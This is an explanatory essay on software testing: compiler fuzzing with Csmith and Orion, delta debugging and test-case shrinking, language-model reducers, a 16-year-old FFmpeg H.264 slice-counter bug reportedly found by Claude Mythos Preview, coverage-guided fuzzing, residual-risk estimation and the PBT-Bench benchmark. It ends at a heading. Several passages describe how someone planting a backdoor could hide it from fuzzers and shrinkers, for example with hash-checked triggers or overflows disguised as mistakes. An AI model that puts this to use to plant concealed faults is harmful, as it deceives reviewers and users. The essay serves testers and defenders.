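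Every program ends by printing a checksum, one number calculated from the final values of its global variables. The tester compiles the program with several compilers, runs each compiled version and compares the checksums. With three or more compilers, if one compiler's checksum differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong. In one case, the version of GCC supplied with Ubuntu Linux produced a program that evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

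Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other main open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. At least eight times, application programmers ran into a wrong-code bug that Csmith had already found.

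Even Csmith's programs rarely triggered these bugs. When the researchers ran a million of the programs through successive compiler versions, GCC 4.5.0 produced wrong code for about 0.005% and LLVM 2.8 for about 0.0002%. Each program therefore had about a one in 18,500 chance of triggering any of GCC's remaining wrong-code bugs, and a tester would need about 55,000 programs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. For LLVM, the tester would need roughly 1.5 million programs, though that estimate is based on only about two failures.

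The existing tests had mostly run the faulty code without triggering the faults. GCC's own test suite ran 75.1% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised this only to 75.6%. The test suite lacked unusual combinations of features. Large programs contain more of these, and in 24-hour tests, programs averaging 81 kilobytes exposed the largest number of distinct crashes.

Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so its tests could not trigger a bug that needed one of these. Shared mistakes were less of a problem than in many differential tests. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suggest this is because compilers optimise programs in very different internal forms.

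### Testing a compiler that has a proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith nevertheless found six wrong-code bugs in it, all in the unverified front end, which reads the source code. One bug made the compiled program evaluate −1 <= 1 as false.

Two further bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on a number inside one instruction. CompCert could therefore produce that instruction with a number that exceeded the limit. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, caught the error.

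CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of these reports. In early 2011 the researchers tested the version under development for about six years of processor time and found no case where it generated wrong code. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimiser. The proof covers inputs that Csmith would never generate, but it leaves out parts of the compiler that the tests also run.

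A weaker tester can benefit from such a proof, because a computer can check it even if the tester could never have written it. The tester still has to find out which parts of the program the proof covers and what it assumes about the rest.

### Deleting code that never runs

A tester with only one compiler can use a metamorphic test instead. In 2014 Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, proposed comparing a program with altered copies of itself. Two programs are equivalent modulo a set of inputs if they give the same output on every input in the set, whatever they do on other inputs. Their tool, Orion, produces such copies as follows:

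1. It compiles a program without optimisation, runs it on the chosen inputs, and records the output and which lines ran.
2. It deletes a random selection of the statements that did not run.
3. It compiles the altered program at several optimisation levels and runs it on the same inputs. If the output changes, the compiler has a bug.

Deleting code that the test inputs never run affects which optimisations a compiler applies, because the compiler must produce code that works for every input, without information about which inputs the tester will use.

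One program from GCC's test suite contained a function with ten checks, each set to stop the program if a value was wrong. All the values were right, so the stop commands never ran. Orion deleted five of them, which made the function short enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy its body into the code that called it. One optimisation then combined several small memory operations into one that read slightly past the end of a data structure. Another treated that read as undefined behaviour and left out instructions that the program needed.

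In eleven months, Orion found 147 developer-confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, 95 of which produced wrong code. It found about as many wrong-code bugs in GCC as Csmith had found in several years, even though GCC's developers had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith found. Nearly all of Orion's starting programs came from Csmith, and none had triggered a bug before Orion changed them. Orion is about 1,500 lines of code, compared with about 40,000 for Csmith, because it only deletes statements that never run, which cannot add undefined behaviour to a valid program.

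Regehr's *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code* presents the method as a form of metamorphic testing. Like other metamorphic tests, it misses bugs that affect both programs in the same way. *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*, by Sun, Le and Su, extends the method to code that runs. *QEMI*, by Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026), applies it to software for quantum computers.

### Delta debugging on eight elements

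Compiler developers can do little with a failing program of 81 kilobytes, and they usually ignore bug reports based on one. Le and colleagues also applied Orion to real software projects and found many inconsistencies, but they shrank only one, a GCC crash, enough to report it. In 1999 the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 unsimplified bug reports and asked volunteers to cut them down by hand.

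Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this work with an algorithm called ddmin. It needs one failing input and an automatic test with three possible results: the failure occurs, the program works, or the result is unclear, for example because the shortened input is invalid. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Split the input into n pieces of about equal size, starting with two.
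2. Test each piece alone. If one fails, keep only that piece and start again with n = 2.
3. Otherwise, test the input with each piece removed in turn. If it still fails without some piece, discard that piece and continue with n − 1 pieces, but never fewer than two.
4. If none of these tests fails, double n, up to one element per piece. Stop if every piece is already a single element.

Suppose an input has eight elements and the program fails only when elements 1, 7 and 8 are all present. The table leaves out tests whose results are already known.

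| Elements left | Pieces | New tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12345678 | 2 | 1234, 5678 | No failure, so use smaller pieces |
| 12345678 | 4 | 12, 34, 56, 78, 345678, 125678 | 125678 fails, so drop 3 and 4 |
| 125678 | 3 | 1278 | It fails, so drop 5 and 6 |
| 1278 | 2 | none | No failure, so use smaller pieces |
| 1278 | 4 | 1, 2, 7, 8, 278, 178 | 178 fails, so drop 2 |
| 178 | 3 | 18, 17 | No failure, so stop |

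The algorithm finds the three necessary elements in 17 tests. Zeller and Hildebrandt count 19 for the same example, but two of theirs repeat earlier tests.

The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear, but a smaller failing input may still exist. For example, removing just one bracket from an unnecessary pair may make the input invalid, so the algorithm can stop with both still there. Guaranteeing the smallest failing subset could require testing every subset, and an input of 100 elements has about 10^30 subsets.

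For an input of n elements, ddmin needs at most n² + 3n tests. If one element causes the failure by itself, it needs no more than about 2 log₂ n, which is 40 tests for a million elements. The measured cases vary almost as widely:

| Failing input | Size before | Size after | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and keyboard actions that crash Mozilla | 95 actions | 3 actions | 82 |
| Web page that crashes Mozilla when printed | 896 lines | 1 line | 57 |
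| C program that crashes GCC | 755 characters | 77 characters | about 730 |
| Random text that crashes the graphics tool CRTPLOT | 1,000,000 characters | 1 character | 24 |
| Random text that crashes the program generator FLEX | 1,000,000 characters | 2,121 characters | 10,619 |

The FLEX result is long because its length triggers the crash. FLEX crashes on any run of 2,121 or more characters without a line break or zero byte, which suggests that a block of memory is too small.

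A second algorithm, dd, is faster when the tester cares more about the difference between passing and failing than about the size of the input. It shrinks the failing input and enlarges a passing one until they are nearly the same. For the C program that crashed GCC, dd took 59 tests to find two characters whose removal stopped the crash. The tester gets two long inputs instead of one short one, but can see exactly which change stops the failure.

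### Shrinking into an invalid input

Deleting parts of a C program can leave a program that still makes two compilers disagree but no longer shows a bug. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a function that creates a variable x, sets it to 2 and returns x + 1. One compiler produces code that correctly returns 3, and a faulty one produces code that returns something else. If the shrinking tool deletes the line that sets x, the function reads x before it has a value, which is undefined behaviour. The code from GCC and Clang then returns different results, so the test still reports a difference even though both compilers are behaving correctly.

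The tool accepts the shorter program and shrinks it further, and is unlikely to return to a program that triggers the real bug. Yang and colleagues had this problem with existing tools and called the resulting programs "small but useless".

Regehr and colleagues built C-Reduce to produce small programs that remain valid. Ordinary delta debugging can only delete text, but C-Reduce also makes changes that affect several places at once, such as removing a function's argument along with the matching value in every call, or replacing a call with the function's body. It repeats its changes until none helps. Testers can reject invalid programs by combining C-Reduce with compiler warnings and tools that detect undefined behaviour.

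The researchers tested their tools on 98 failing programs from Csmith, of 37 to 297 kilobytes each. In most cases, at least one tool reduced the program to a valid one smaller than half a kilobyte. C-Reduce's results were on average more than 25 times smaller than those of a delta debugger that deletes whole lines.

### Shrinking the random choices

C-Reduce depends on detailed knowledge of C, and writing a similar tool for every kind of input would take a lot of work. The Python testing tool Hypothesis avoids this by shrinking the random choices that produced the input. MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, explain that a generator is an ordinary program apart from the random bits it reads. By recording those bits, Hypothesis can change them and rerun the generator to get a different input.

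Hypothesis ranks shorter sequences of bits ahead of longer ones and breaks ties in favor of the sequence that comes first in dictionary order, with 0 before 1. Shorter sequences usually produce smaller inputs because the generator has made fewer choices. In Csmith, for instance, the correlation between sequence length and program size is 0.73.

Their worked example tests a program that crashes on unbalanced trees, in which one side of a branch is at least two levels taller than the other. The generator reads a bit at each point. If the bit is 1, it makes a branch and then generates the two sides, and if the bit is 0, it makes a leaf. The first failing tree has 12 branches and comes from this sequence of 25 bits:

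1101101100001101101001000

Hypothesis replaces a long stretch of bits with a shorter stretch of zeros, which turns a whole subtree into a leaf and leaves 15 bits:

101101101001000

Another such replacement gives 1011000, a tree with three branches. Finally, still without using any information about trees, Hypothesis swaps two bits to get 1010100, which has the same length but comes earlier in dictionary order. The first branch of this tree has a leaf on its left and two levels of branches on its right, so the imbalance is easy to see.

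The original generator produces every shrunken input, so each one keeps any property that the generator guarantees. If a generator builds only sorted lists, shrinking will never produce an unsorted one. If the generator sometimes produces invalid inputs, shrinking may too. The most common failure is a sequence that runs out of bits before the generator has finished, which Hypothesis discards. MacIver and Donaldson report that Hypothesis gives somewhat smaller results than other property-based testing tools but can be a fair bit slower.

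### When the smaller input shows a different bug

Even a valid shrunken input may fail for a different reason from the original, a problem testers call slippage. Zeller and Hildebrandt saw it in NROFF, a Unix text formatter that crashed on 1,000 random characters. When they accepted any crash as a failure, ddmin reduced the input to 2 characters, which triggered a different crash. When they required the crash to happen at the same point in the program, reached through the same chain of function calls, 60 characters remained.

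The stricter test took 3,547 runs instead of 55. An even stricter test, such as one that compares the program's whole memory, would leave a still longer input, because more of the original input affects what it compares. Slippage is also harder to detect when a program gives wrong answers instead of crashing, because a wrong answer does not show where the program went wrong.

Slippage can help a tester by exposing a second bug, but it can also hide a planted fault behind an accidental one. Suppose a sorting function accidentally drops duplicates and also has a planted fault that triggers when the first element is one particular 64-bit number. A tester finds a failing list that starts with that number and contains a duplicate. The shrinker may well reduce the list to [0, 0], so the tester fixes the duplicate bug and believes the problem is solved. Rerunning the original list after the fix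 would expose the planted fault, so the tester should keep every original failing input.

### Language models as shrinkers

Language models can suggest changes that fixed rules would miss, but a model working alone cannot check whether the smaller input will still fail. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) compares two ways of using one. In the first, the model reads a failing input and writes a shorter one directly, which worked for only 40% of the bugs and for 16% of those in tasks with difficulty grade D. In the second, the model writes a small program that splits up the input, and ddmin searches by running the faulty program and a correct one on each candidate. With this method, at least half of the inputs lost nearly all their content and still triggered the bug. It also uses less text, because the model does not have to read the whole input.

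*Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) gives the model a larger role. An agent studies the failing program, proposes a way to shrink it, runs the result and revises its approach. A second agent turns successful attempts into general strategies for later use. On 90 failing programs in three languages, the system consistently produced smaller programs than the best existing tools.

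Both systems run the program to check whether a proposed input still fails. A weaker tester can therefore use a shrinker they do not understand or fully trust, as long as they repeat the final test themselves. A bad suggestion wastes time, but it cannot make a passing input look like a failing one. The tester still has to check that the input is valid and triggers the original bug.

### What a weaker tester gains

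A short failing input can let a tester with little expertise recognize a bug. Regehr and colleagues shrank one failing program to a dozen lines. It stores 30,155 and reads it back twice, the second time using only the lowest 13 bits as a signed number. The second result should be −2,613, but GCC 4.4.0 produced a program that printed 30,155 both times. A tester can see that this is wrong without working out the right answer, because a signed 13-bit number can't be larger than 4,095. The original program was at least 37 kilobytes long, so nobody could have checked it this way.

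Shrinking often reveals the trigger of a planted fault. If a sorting function returns an empty list whenever the first element is one particular 64-bit number, a shrinker removes every other element and then tries to simplify the number. Any change to the number makes the failure disappear, so the final input is a list containing only that number. An accidental bug tends to shrink to something plain like [0, 0], so a long number with no pattern suggests that someone chose it, and the tester can search the code for it.

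The shrunken input is only one of the inputs that trigger the bug. Shrinking would produce the same list if the bug appeared whenever the number was anywhere in the list, so the tester has to try variations to find the actual rule. Someone planting a backdoor can also choose a trigger that is hard to shrink. If the function misbehaves only when all the elements add up to a certain total, removing any nonzero element changes the total. A tool that only deletes elements will probably return the whole list, and nothing in it will look unusual.

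All these methods need a failing input, and they do not make the first failure more likely. If the trigger is as rare as one particular 64-bit number, the shrinker will almost certainly never run.

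## A 16-year-old FFmpeg bug: what guided fuzzing can and cannot reach

A shrinker needs a failing input to start from, and testers of large programs often look for one with coverage-guided fuzzing. A fuzzer can reach triggers that random inputs would almost never hit if it gets some sign that an input is getting closer. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a bug in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed library for reading and writing video and audio. A single video frame divided into 65,536 pieces triggers the bug, and a fuzzer gets almost no sign that it is getting closer to that number.

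### A marker that is also a slice number

The bug is in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video compression format. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the cause in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. H.264 divides each frame into macroblocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups them into one or more slices. When the decoder smooths the edge of a macroblock, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring macroblock, but only if both belong to the same slice, so it keeps a table of which slice each position in the frame belongs to.

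Each table entry has 16 bits, so the largest number it can hold is 65,535. FFmpeg fills the new table with that number to mark positions that no slice owns yet. The decoder numbers the slices with a 32-bit counter, which the code did not cap. Ordinary frames have a handful of slices, so the counter never comes near 65,535. But a frame with 65,536 slices includes one numbered 65,535, which matches every unused entry. The decoder then treats a nonexistent neighbour as part of that slice, writes to memory it should not touch, and crashes.

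The marker dates from 2003, but the collision became a vulnerability only when developers reorganised the code in 2010, so Carlini and colleagues call the bug 16 years old. They do not rate it as critical. FFmpeg's *Commit graph*, the log of changes to the program, shows that a repair in March 2026 made the decoder reject any slice numbered 65,535 or higher.

### Five million runs of one line

Anthropic announced the finding on its *Project Glasswing* page (2026), which is the source of the statement that automated testing tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. News sites such as PiunikaWeb repeated the number and credited Anthropic. Anthropic does not explain on the page which line it meant or how it counted the hits, and Carlini and colleagues do not mention the figure in their account of the bug.

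Running a line five million times may also test it less thoroughly than it seems. A frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has 8,160 macroblocks, so if the line runs once per macroblock, about 613 frames, or 20 seconds of video, would run it five million times. All of those frames could have had fewer than ten slices. GCC's test suite likewise ran most of the compiler's faulty lines without triggering the faults.

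Fuzzing was finding plenty of other bugs in FFmpeg. According to the change log, Google's continuous fuzzing found ten of the faults that developers fixed between 6 and 15 March 2026, the same period as the slice repair.

### The fuzzing loop

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs and repeats these steps:

1. It picks an input from its collection and mutates it, for example by flipping bits, overwriting bytes, or copying one stretch of the file to another place.
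2. It runs the program on the result. Extra instructions, which the compiler added beforehand, record which parts of the code run.
3. If the program crashes, it saves the input for the tester.
4. If the run reached something new, it adds the input to the collection. Otherwise it throws the input away.

AFL++, a successor to afl, identifies new runs by recording jumps from one block of code to the next, according to its *Technical Details* documentation. If one run goes through blocks A, B, C, D and E, and another goes through A, B, C, A and E, the second counts as new because it jumps from C to A and from A to E. A third run that goes through A, B and C three times before continuing to D and E makes no new jumps.

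A guided fuzzer can save many tests by keeping partial successes. Suppose a program crashes only when the first four bytes of a file have particular values, and it checks them one at a time. A random file passes all four checks about once in 4.3 billion tries. A guided fuzzer gets the first byte right after about 256 tries at that byte, keeps the file because it reached the second check, and continues from there. All four bytes take about 1,000 tries, plus those spent mutating other bytes.

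### Getting past exact comparisons

Most programs would compare all four bytes in one instruction. A file with three correct bytes then takes the same path as a file with none, so the fuzzer can no longer find the bytes in stages. Fuzzer developers have found three ways around this.

One is to have the compiler split a four-byte comparison into four single-byte comparisons, so that the fuzzer can again match the value in stages. For the sorting function that misbehaves when the first element is one particular 64-bit number, eight single-byte comparisons cut the search to about 2,000 tries, counting only those that change the right bytes. This works only if the tester has also added a check that stops the program when the list is sorted wrongly.

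Input matching can be faster still. The fuzzer records both values in each comparison while the program runs. If the program compares 1,234 with 987,654,321, and the bytes of 1,234 also appear in the input, the fuzzer overwrites them with 987,654,321 and reruns the program. This works when the program compares part of its input directly, or after a simple change such as reversing the byte order.

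Concolic execution handles comparisons that come after arithmetic. The tool runs the program on a real input, records each branch as a condition on the input bytes, then reverses one condition and gives the whole set to an SMT solver. If a branch requires 3x + 7 to equal 1,000,000, copying 1,000,000 into the input would fail, but the solver returns 333,331.

A hidden number is therefore much easier to find when the tester can instrument the code rather than only run it. An attacker planting a backdoor can respond by checking a cryptographic hash of the input instead of the input itself. A hash mixes up the bytes so thoroughly that partial matches give no guidance, and a solver cannot practically reverse it.

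### From 5 slices to 65,536

The FFmpeg bug also depends on an exact comparison, between a slice number and a table entry, but that comparison already succeeds in ordinary video. The decoder makes it for one macroblock after another, and the numbers match whenever two neighbours belong to the same slice, so the fuzzer records both outcomes within a few frames. When slice 65,535 matches an unused entry, the comparison succeeds for the wrong reason, but the program makes a jump the fuzzer has already recorded.

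Splitting the comparison into bytes also adds nothing, because ordinary neighbours have already matched on every byte. A lack of information about comparisons probably didn't hide the bug either, since the instructions for testers in an older version of FFmpeg's *target_dec_fuzzer.c*, the program that feeds fuzzed data to the decoders, included switching on comparison tracing.

Input matching also has no bytes to overwrite with 65,535, because the decoder gets the slice number by counting slices rather than reading it from the file. A solver has the same difficulty, since after five slices the counter is 5 whatever bytes they contain. Concolic execution would have to construct a file with a sixth slice, then a seventh, and so on, and each slice adds more branches to explore. Even if the decoder had only two paths through a slice, 100 slices would allow about 10^30 combinations.

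Fuzzers do take some account of repetition. AFL++ counts how often each jump occurs and sorts the counts into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It treats an input as new if the input moves a jump's count into a range that jump had not reached before. Debian's copy of another AFL++ document, *MapDensity.md*, justifies the ranges on the grounds that the difference between 23 and 24 passes is not very interesting. Older LLVM documentation lists the same ranges for the counters in LLVM's compiler.

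A fuzzer with these ranges may keep a file when the number of slices grows from 5 to 8, and again at 16, 32 and 128, but it can't distinguish 129 slices from 65,000. Even the lower ranges are an unreliable guide to the number of slices per frame, because the counts cover the whole run. A file of 128 frames with one slice each also reaches the top range, and once the fuzzer has kept that file, putting 128 slices into a single frame no longer counts as progress.

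Limits on input size can make the trigger impossible to reach. The current version of FFmpeg's *target_dec_fuzzer.c* allows frames of up to 4,096 × 4,096 pixels, which is 65,536 macroblocks. A valid slice contains at least one macroblock, so a valid frame of the largest permitted size could trigger the bug only if every slice contained exactly one. The sample command in the same file limits each input to 100,000 bytes, or about 1.5 bytes per slice, which is too few even for the slice's header. For a tester who copies the command, p is zero however long the fuzzer runs. A Google build script allows a million bytes for a related group of FFmpeg tests, or about 15 bytes per slice, which might be just enough.

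There are good reasons for such limits. Niedermayer (2019), in *tools/target_dec_fuzzer*, capped the total number of pixels to reduce "uninteresting timeouts". Small inputs also run faster, so the fuzzer can try more of them, and most bugs do not need large ones. But the fuzzer will miss any bug that needs an input above the limit.

### Climbing a numeric score

Fuzzers favor inputs that reach new code because they can measure coverage in any program. A tester who knows what to look for can replace coverage with a more specific goal. *Targeted Property-Based Testing* (Löscher and Sagonas, 2017) added this to property-based tests. The tester writes a rule as usual, along with a function that scores each input. The tool changes the current input slightly and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes accepts a lower score too, so that it doesn't get stuck on an input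 that no single change can improve. One case study searched for wireless sensor network layouts that use a lot of energy.

Suppose a tester had used the number of slices in one frame as the score, so that every added slice counted as progress. Starting from 5 slices and adding one at a time, the search would need 65,531 successful steps to reach 65,536. If a mutation could copy all the existing slices to new positions in the frame, 14 doublings would be enough, because 5 × 2^14 is 81,920. The search itself looks easy, though the tester would still have to raise the limit on file size.

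Choosing the score is the hard part. A tester who had noticed that a 16-bit table held values from a 32-bit counter would have had a strong reason to pick the slice count, but could also have written the failing file directly or fixed the code. Without that knowledge, the slice count is one of many quantities in H.264 that a tester might try to increase.

A weaker tester could still look for counter overflows without understanding the decoder. The format's specification lists everything that may occur more than once, and the tester could try each repeatable item just below and just above 255 and 65,535, the limits of 8-bit and 16-bit counters. This is similar to filling words with ones to test long arithmetic, because the tester guesses the kind of mistake without guessing where it is. A fuzzer could also favor files that execute any jump more times, with no ceiling at 128, but it would then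 collect many files that only make the decoder run longer.

Someone planting a fault could copy the structure of this bug. A counter that overflows after 65,536 repetitions needs no secret number or hash in the code, and a reviewer who found it would probably take it for a mistake. Whoever planted the fault could also count something no tester would think to increase, such as slices whose length in bytes is divisible by 7.

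### Finding the bug by reading the code

Mythos Preview found the bug by reading the source code, where the size of the table entries and the missing limit on the counter are both visible. A reader who connects the two can work out the trigger, however unlikely random inputs are to hit it. The SMT solver that Kryptos Logic ran on OpenSSL's squaring routine also worked from the code instead of relying on random inputs, but someone had to select a few lines for it and state the right rule, while Mythos Preview had to find the relevant lines itself.

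Carlini and colleagues gave the model FFmpeg's source code and a working copy of the program on an isolated system, with a short prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they had each run focus on a different file. The model first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the researchers started with the highest-rated ones. In a typical run, the model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code if needed. It then reports that it found no bug, or describes the bug and provides an input that demonstrates it. A final run reviews the report and filters out trivial problems.

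The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000, or tens of dollars per run. It also found several other important vulnerabilities. The price of the one run that finds a bug can be misleading because, as Carlini and colleagues point out about a similar search of the operating system OpenBSD, nobody knows in advance which run will succeed.

The researchers checked the model's reports by running the inputs with AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it accesses memory it should not. They had not yet had a false alarm. A weaker tester can repeat this check without knowing anything about H.264.

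Other evidence suggests that the FFmpeg bug was not a lucky find. Carlini and colleagues also ran their models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories. Two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, each produced 150 to 175 in the mildest category and about 100 in the next. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports from public records that high and critical vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The article also reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but did not see it find entirely new kinds of bug.

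Other people soon found the FFmpeg bug again with different models, but only after Anthropic had published the explanation. *Detecting a 21-Year-Old FFmpeg Vulnerability Using LLM-Augmented Datalog Analysis* describes one such attempt, from April 2026, in which a language model extracted 2,489 facts from 16 functions of the H.264 decoder. A logic engine applied general rules to these facts, such as flagging any counter that the code increases but never checks against an upper limit. The rules flagged a different counter from the one behind the bug. The model then read the surrounding code and found that, in the version under study, a check on the number of slices printed a warning and let decoding continue.

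The request in that experiment named the right decoder and the flaws to look for, mismatched integer types and counters without limits. This gave away most of the answer, so the result shows that another system could recognise the bug when pointed at it. The write-up concludes that neither the model nor the rules could have found the bug alone, which is hard to accept because Mythos Preview had found it without such rules.

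For a weaker tester, the most important question is whether smaller models can find these bugs too. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested cheap models on two other bugs Anthropic had found, giving each model the faulty function and some context. All eight models found a simple memory error in the operating system FreeBSD. On a subtler OpenBSD bug that depends on how 32-bit numbers wrap around, only one of eight fully explained the bug, and another described the code as robust. Fort's company, AISLE, has its own bug-finding system and argues that the system around a model matters more than the model.

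The small models also struggled to recognise correct code. When Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, only one was right every time, and three reported a vulnerability every time. Running the code to check each reported bug would expose these false alarms, but it would not catch the bugs a model missed. A tester who relies on a small model also has to find the right function among thousands.

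### What a long run without failures shows

The 3/n rule has no equivalent for a model that reads a program and finds nothing, because nobody knows how likely the model was to notice a given kind of fault. Fuzzing at least produces numbers to work with. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) asked what assurance a fuzzing campaign gives if it exposes no bugs, and when it is safe to stop.

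In *STADS* (2018), Böhme developed an answer from the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Each input is like a captured animal, and the path it takes through the program is its species. The residual risk is U, the chance that the next input takes a path that no earlier input took. A standard estimate is U ≈ f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. We can justify this by treating each of the n inputs in turn as the next one. Its path would be new only if no other input had taken it, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

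If a billion inputs have produced 20 paths that occurred only once, the estimate is 20 in a billion, or 2 × 10⁻⁸. Böhme measured a chance of about that size 100 hours into one campaign. If a first crash always counts as a new path, the chance that the next input causes the first crash is at most U. A large U is a reason to keep fuzzing, because the fuzzer is still finding untested behaviour.

*STADS* limits the conclusion to inputs the fuzzer can generate. With the 100,000-byte limit, none of a fuzzer's inputs contains 65,536 slices, so its estimate of U would not apply to the FFmpeg bug even if it were exactly right.

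Estimates for coverage-guided fuzzers also tend to be too optimistic. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk. The formula assumes independent draws from one distribution, but a fuzzer changes its distribution whenever it keeps an input. When an input reaches a rare path, the fuzzer mutates that input many times, and many of the mutants take the same path. The path then no longer counts towards f₁, even though finding it was a rare event.

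*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) estimates the largest difference in resource use that a program might show between two runs. It extrapolates from differences the fuzzer has already observed, much as engineers estimate the worst flood in a century from several decades of records. This can work when moderate differences precede large ones, but a decoder that behaves correctly on every frame with fewer than 65,000 slices provides no moderate differences to extrapolate from.

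Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, analysed more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. They found that with twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines by some factor. If that factor is two, ten more bugs require about 1,000 times as many machines. This follows from the 3/p rule if each remaining bug has half the trigger probability of the last, because each then takes twice as many tests to find.

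To use fuzzing time efficiently, *Raise or Check?* (2026) predicts which days' changes to a project are likely to have introduced a vulnerability and schedules more fuzzing for those days. In a simulation using records of 15 projects and 968 vulnerability reports, the best strategy needed about 92 extra fuzzing sessions per vulnerability. The predictions are based on vulnerabilities that people eventually found and reported, so they are a poor guide to changes whose author was trying to avoid attention.

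Böhme's estimate has a similar weakness. It uses the rare paths the fuzzer has found to estimate how many it has missed. This is reasonable for accidental faults, which are scattered through a program, some slightly easier to reach than others. But an author who plants a fault can run the same fuzzer first and move the trigger until the fuzzer no longer finds it. If the rest of the program is ordinary, f₁ falls as the campaign continues and the estimated risk falls with it, even if the trigger needs an input just over the size limit, which the fuzzer will never try.

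## PBT-Bench: language models searching for planted bugs

Mythos Preview found the FFmpeg bug by reading the code. Language models can also write property-based tests, which may suit a weaker tester better because anyone can run the tests and look at the inputs that fail. In May 2026, Jing and colleagues released PBT-Bench to measure how well models write such tests. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and gave each model the library's documentation as its only guide to correct behaviour. When told to write property-based tests, the eight models in the original study found 42.1% to 83.4% of the planted bugs (their recall).

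### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 100 problems with an average of 3.65 bugs each. For each problem, the model being tested gets a faulty library, its documentation, and an existing test suite that passes despite the bugs. A language model proposed the bugs, and the researchers accepted only those that broke a documented rule, were hard to spot in a short reading of the code, and appeared every time on a definite set of inputs. Each bug also had to lie at least two function calls below the functions that users call directly.

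PBT-Bench also requires every bug to have a generator that exposes it within 200 inputs and that a tester could design from the documentation alone. Generic random inputs almost never trigger most of the bugs, although Hypothesis's ready-made generators are enough to expose some of the easiest.

The bugs fall into three levels of difficulty. The 87 bugs at level 1 need at most one condition on the input, such as a number in a certain range. The 184 at level 2 need several conditions at once. The 94 at level 3 involve more than one call to the library, so the tester has to generate sequences of operations or compare the results of several runs.

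To score a model, the researchers run each of its tests on the faulty library, remove one bug, and run the test again. The test has found that bug if it fails the first time and passes the second. They repeat this for every bug in the problem.

This rule needs a repaired library, which a real tester does not have. A mistaken test that fails on both the buggy and the repaired library does not lower recall, so recall does not measure false alarms. The rule can also deny credit for a good test. If one broad test triggers two bugs, removing either bug leaves the other, so the test still fails and counts as finding neither.

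### A configuration file that exposes one bug

One of the planted bugs is in tomlkit, a library that reads and writes TOML, a format for configuration files. In a TOML file, the heading [a.t1] starts a section called t1 inside a table called a. The parts of a table need not be next to each other, so a file can contain [a.t1], then [b.t2], then [a.t3]. According to the documentation, tomlkit should treat the scattered parts as one table and preserve that table when it reads the file and writes it out again.

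As tomlkit reads a file, it merges each new part of a table with the earlier ones. The planted bug makes it store the merged table in the position of the first part instead of the last. The trigger region is the set of files in which a table has three or more parts with other tables between them, such as [a.t1], [b.t2], [a.t3], [b.t4], [a.t5]. For these files, tomlkit writes output that defines the same table more than once, which TOML forbids.

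The check is easy to write. The test reads a file, writes it out, reads the result, and compares the data from the two readings. Whether it finds the bug depends on the generator. An obvious generator, which builds random nested Python dictionaries and lets tomlkit turn them into TOML, cannot trigger the bug. A dictionary holds each table only once, so tomlkit writes all of the table's parts together, and p is zero.

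A better generator writes the headings itself, picking a random table name for each and numbering the sections so that no two clash. With five headings, the bug appears only if the first, third and fifth share a name and the second and fourth have other names. If there are three names to choose from, p is (1/3)² × (2/3)², or about 5%. If there are 1,000 names, even two headings rarely share one.

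| Generator | Trigger probability | Chance that 200 inputs expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nested dictionaries that tomlkit writes as TOML | 0 | 0 |
| Five headings, 1,000 table names | 1 in a million | 0.02% |
| Five headings, three table names | 5% | over 99.99% |
| Eight headings, two table names | 50% | almost certain |

A tester could come up with the last generator without reading tomlkit's code. The documentation has a rule about scattered tables, so the tester needs a generator that scatters tables often, which it can do by using very few names.

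This planted bug also recreates a real one. The example from an old bug report fails on tomlkit 0.7.2, passes on 0.8.0 and on the benchmark's version, and fails again once the researchers add their bug. They verified such a match for only a few of the 365 bugs, though the rest are of familiar kinds, such as off-by-one boundaries and inverted conditions.

### Recall with and without the property-testing prompt

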